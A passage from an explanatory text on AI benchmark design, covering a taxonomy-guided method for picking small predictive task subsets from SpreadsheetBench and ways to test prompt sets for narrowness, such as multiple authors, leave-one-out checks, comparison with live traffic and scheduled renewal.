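Vasilescu and colleagues added cleanliness as an axis after repeatedly finding tables with missing values. But they couldn't measure it reliably, so their analysis leaves out an axis they knew mattered.

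They then used GPT-4.1 to label SpreadsheetBench, a popular public benchmark of 912 questions from online forums. They checked some labels by hand but didn't calculate agreement. More than 400 of the tasks came under "Formulas, Logic & Automation", while some other types had only a handful. The formula count may be too high, because GPT-4.1 tended to use that label for anything that fitted nowhere else. Nearly all the requests were well specified, so the benchmark hardly tests vague ones, even though every question came from a real person. People who post on a forum probably explain their problem more carefully than people typing to an assistant.

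To choose a small set, Vasilescu and colleagues used past test results and added one task at a time.

1. For each remaining task, predict the full scores of past configurations from their results on that task and those already chosen. Measure accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones.
2. Keep every task whose $R^2$ is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best. These are the near-ties.
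3. Among the near-ties, add the task that most increases the set's diversity, which is its average coverage of the taxonomy's axes.
4. Repeat until the set is full.

If $S$ is the set so far and $B_\epsilon$ contains the near-ties, step 3 chooses

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in B_\epsilon} \operatorname{Div}(S \cup \{t\}).$$

The table compares methods for choosing ten tasks, using 99 test runs with complete results on 715 tasks. All the $R^2$ values are for runs not used to choose the tasks. For the last two $R^2$ columns, the selection used only earlier runs.

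| How they chose the ten tasks | $R^2$, runs in random order | $R^2$, later runs, all history | $R^2$, later runs, recent history only | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.689 | 0.379 | 0.472 | 0.649 |
| Near-ties by diversity ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | **0.731** | **0.493** | **0.496** | 0.815 |
| Near-ties at random ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 0.626 | 0.275 | 0.324 | 0.588 |
| Entirely at random | 0.567 | 0.301 | 0.338 | 0.490 |
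| At random across taxonomy categories | 0.602 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.665 |
| Diversity alone | 0.490 | −0.014 | 0.067 | **0.820** |

Breaking near-ties by diversity gave the best predictions and almost the highest diversity. Choosing among them at random did worse, so the benefit came from the taxonomy and not just from relaxing the accuracy rule. Vasilescu and colleagues explain that selecting by accuracy alone favors tasks that happen to fit past results, and that the diversity rule partly prevents this.

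The bottom row is evidence against the full-grid argument, because the ten tasks that covered the taxonomy best predicted the full score least accurately. One possible reason is that the diversity measure uses only the range on a numerical axis such as workbook size, so one tiny workbook and one enormous one give full coverage.

The evidence is limited because the 99 runs represent only 46 different set-ups from one company, and the results for the random methods are averages of just three draws. On a larger set of logs with missing results, choosing near-ties at random did slightly better in one of the six comparisons. Also, the target is the full benchmark's score, so if that benchmark is narrow, a set that predicts the score perfectly will be narrow too.

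The small sets also predicted results for much later configurations poorly when they were selected using only a little recent history. On the logs with gaps, including configurations with as few as 5% of their results, $R^2$ was −1.24 for accuracy alone and −0.28 with diversity as the tie-breaker ($\epsilon = 0.1$), both worse than guessing the average. The positive values in the table suggest that missing data caused part of this failure. Vasilescu and colleagues recommend using the small sets to compare versions from the same period and choosing new tasks as the configurations change.

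Teams at Microsoft also used the taxonomy to audit their benchmarks. They labelled benchmark tasks and a sample of real usage on the same axes, then looked for kinds of task and workbook that users had but the benchmarks lacked. Vasilescu and colleagues don't say how large the gaps were. The audit depends less on prediction than the small sets do, and it can find gaps that wouldn't show up in a coverage figure for the benchmark alone.

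### Checks for narrowness

The simplest test for narrowness is to have several authors write prompts for the same cells without seeing each other's work. In the earlier example, 486 prompts by one author were worth about 45 independent ones. If six authors each write 81 prompts, and only prompts by the same author are correlated, the set is worth about 187. Designers can also score each author's prompts separately. If the ranking of systems varies between authors by more than chance would explain, it depends on who wrote the prompts. Six language models are a poor substitute for six people, because different models produce similar text.

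Designers can also leave out one category at a time and recalculate the result. In the previous section's example, generator X led generator Y by 24, 16, 12 and 8 points in four domains and trailed by 8 and 20 in the other two, for an average lead of 5.3 points. Without its best domain, X leads by 1.6 points, and without its worst, by 10.4. No single domain decides the order, but without its two best domains X would trail by 2 points. The same figures give a rough idea of how a missing domain could affect the result. To reverse the order, an equally weighted seventh domain would have to favour Y by more than 32 points, a bigger gap than in any of the six. Designers can also leave out the prompts from each author or template in turn, which would quickly expose repeats like the raccoon prompts in PartiPrompts.

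Comparison with live requests can reveal a missing category, which leaving things out can't. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compares SWE-bench with real coding traffic on six axes, using *total variation distance*. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of category $i$ in the prompt set and in live traffic, the distance is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The distance between the two sets of shares is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Multiplying this distance by the gap between a system's best and worst category scores gives the largest error the wrong shares can cause in its average score. Suppose live requests to image generators were split 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% across the six domains. The distance from an equal split is 0.27, so if success rates range from 50% to 80%, the error is at most 8 points. This limit assumes that prompts and live requests in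 the same domain are equally hard, which the designers can test by running a sample of both.

They should also count the live requests that fit nowhere in the grid. If 300 randomly chosen requests all fit, the share of all live requests that don't is probably below 1%. Like any user log, the sample will miss people who gave up on the product.

Finally, designers can renew the set on a schedule. In the running example, they could replace one prompt per cell every six months, drawing the new ones from recent requests where possible. They could use the 324 prompts that stay to check whether a system had changed, and the whole set would be new after 18 months. At each renewal, they should run several older systems on the new prompts. If every system's score falls by about the same amount, the new prompts are probably harder. If the systems' ranking changes, the old prompts may no longer represent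 what people ask for.
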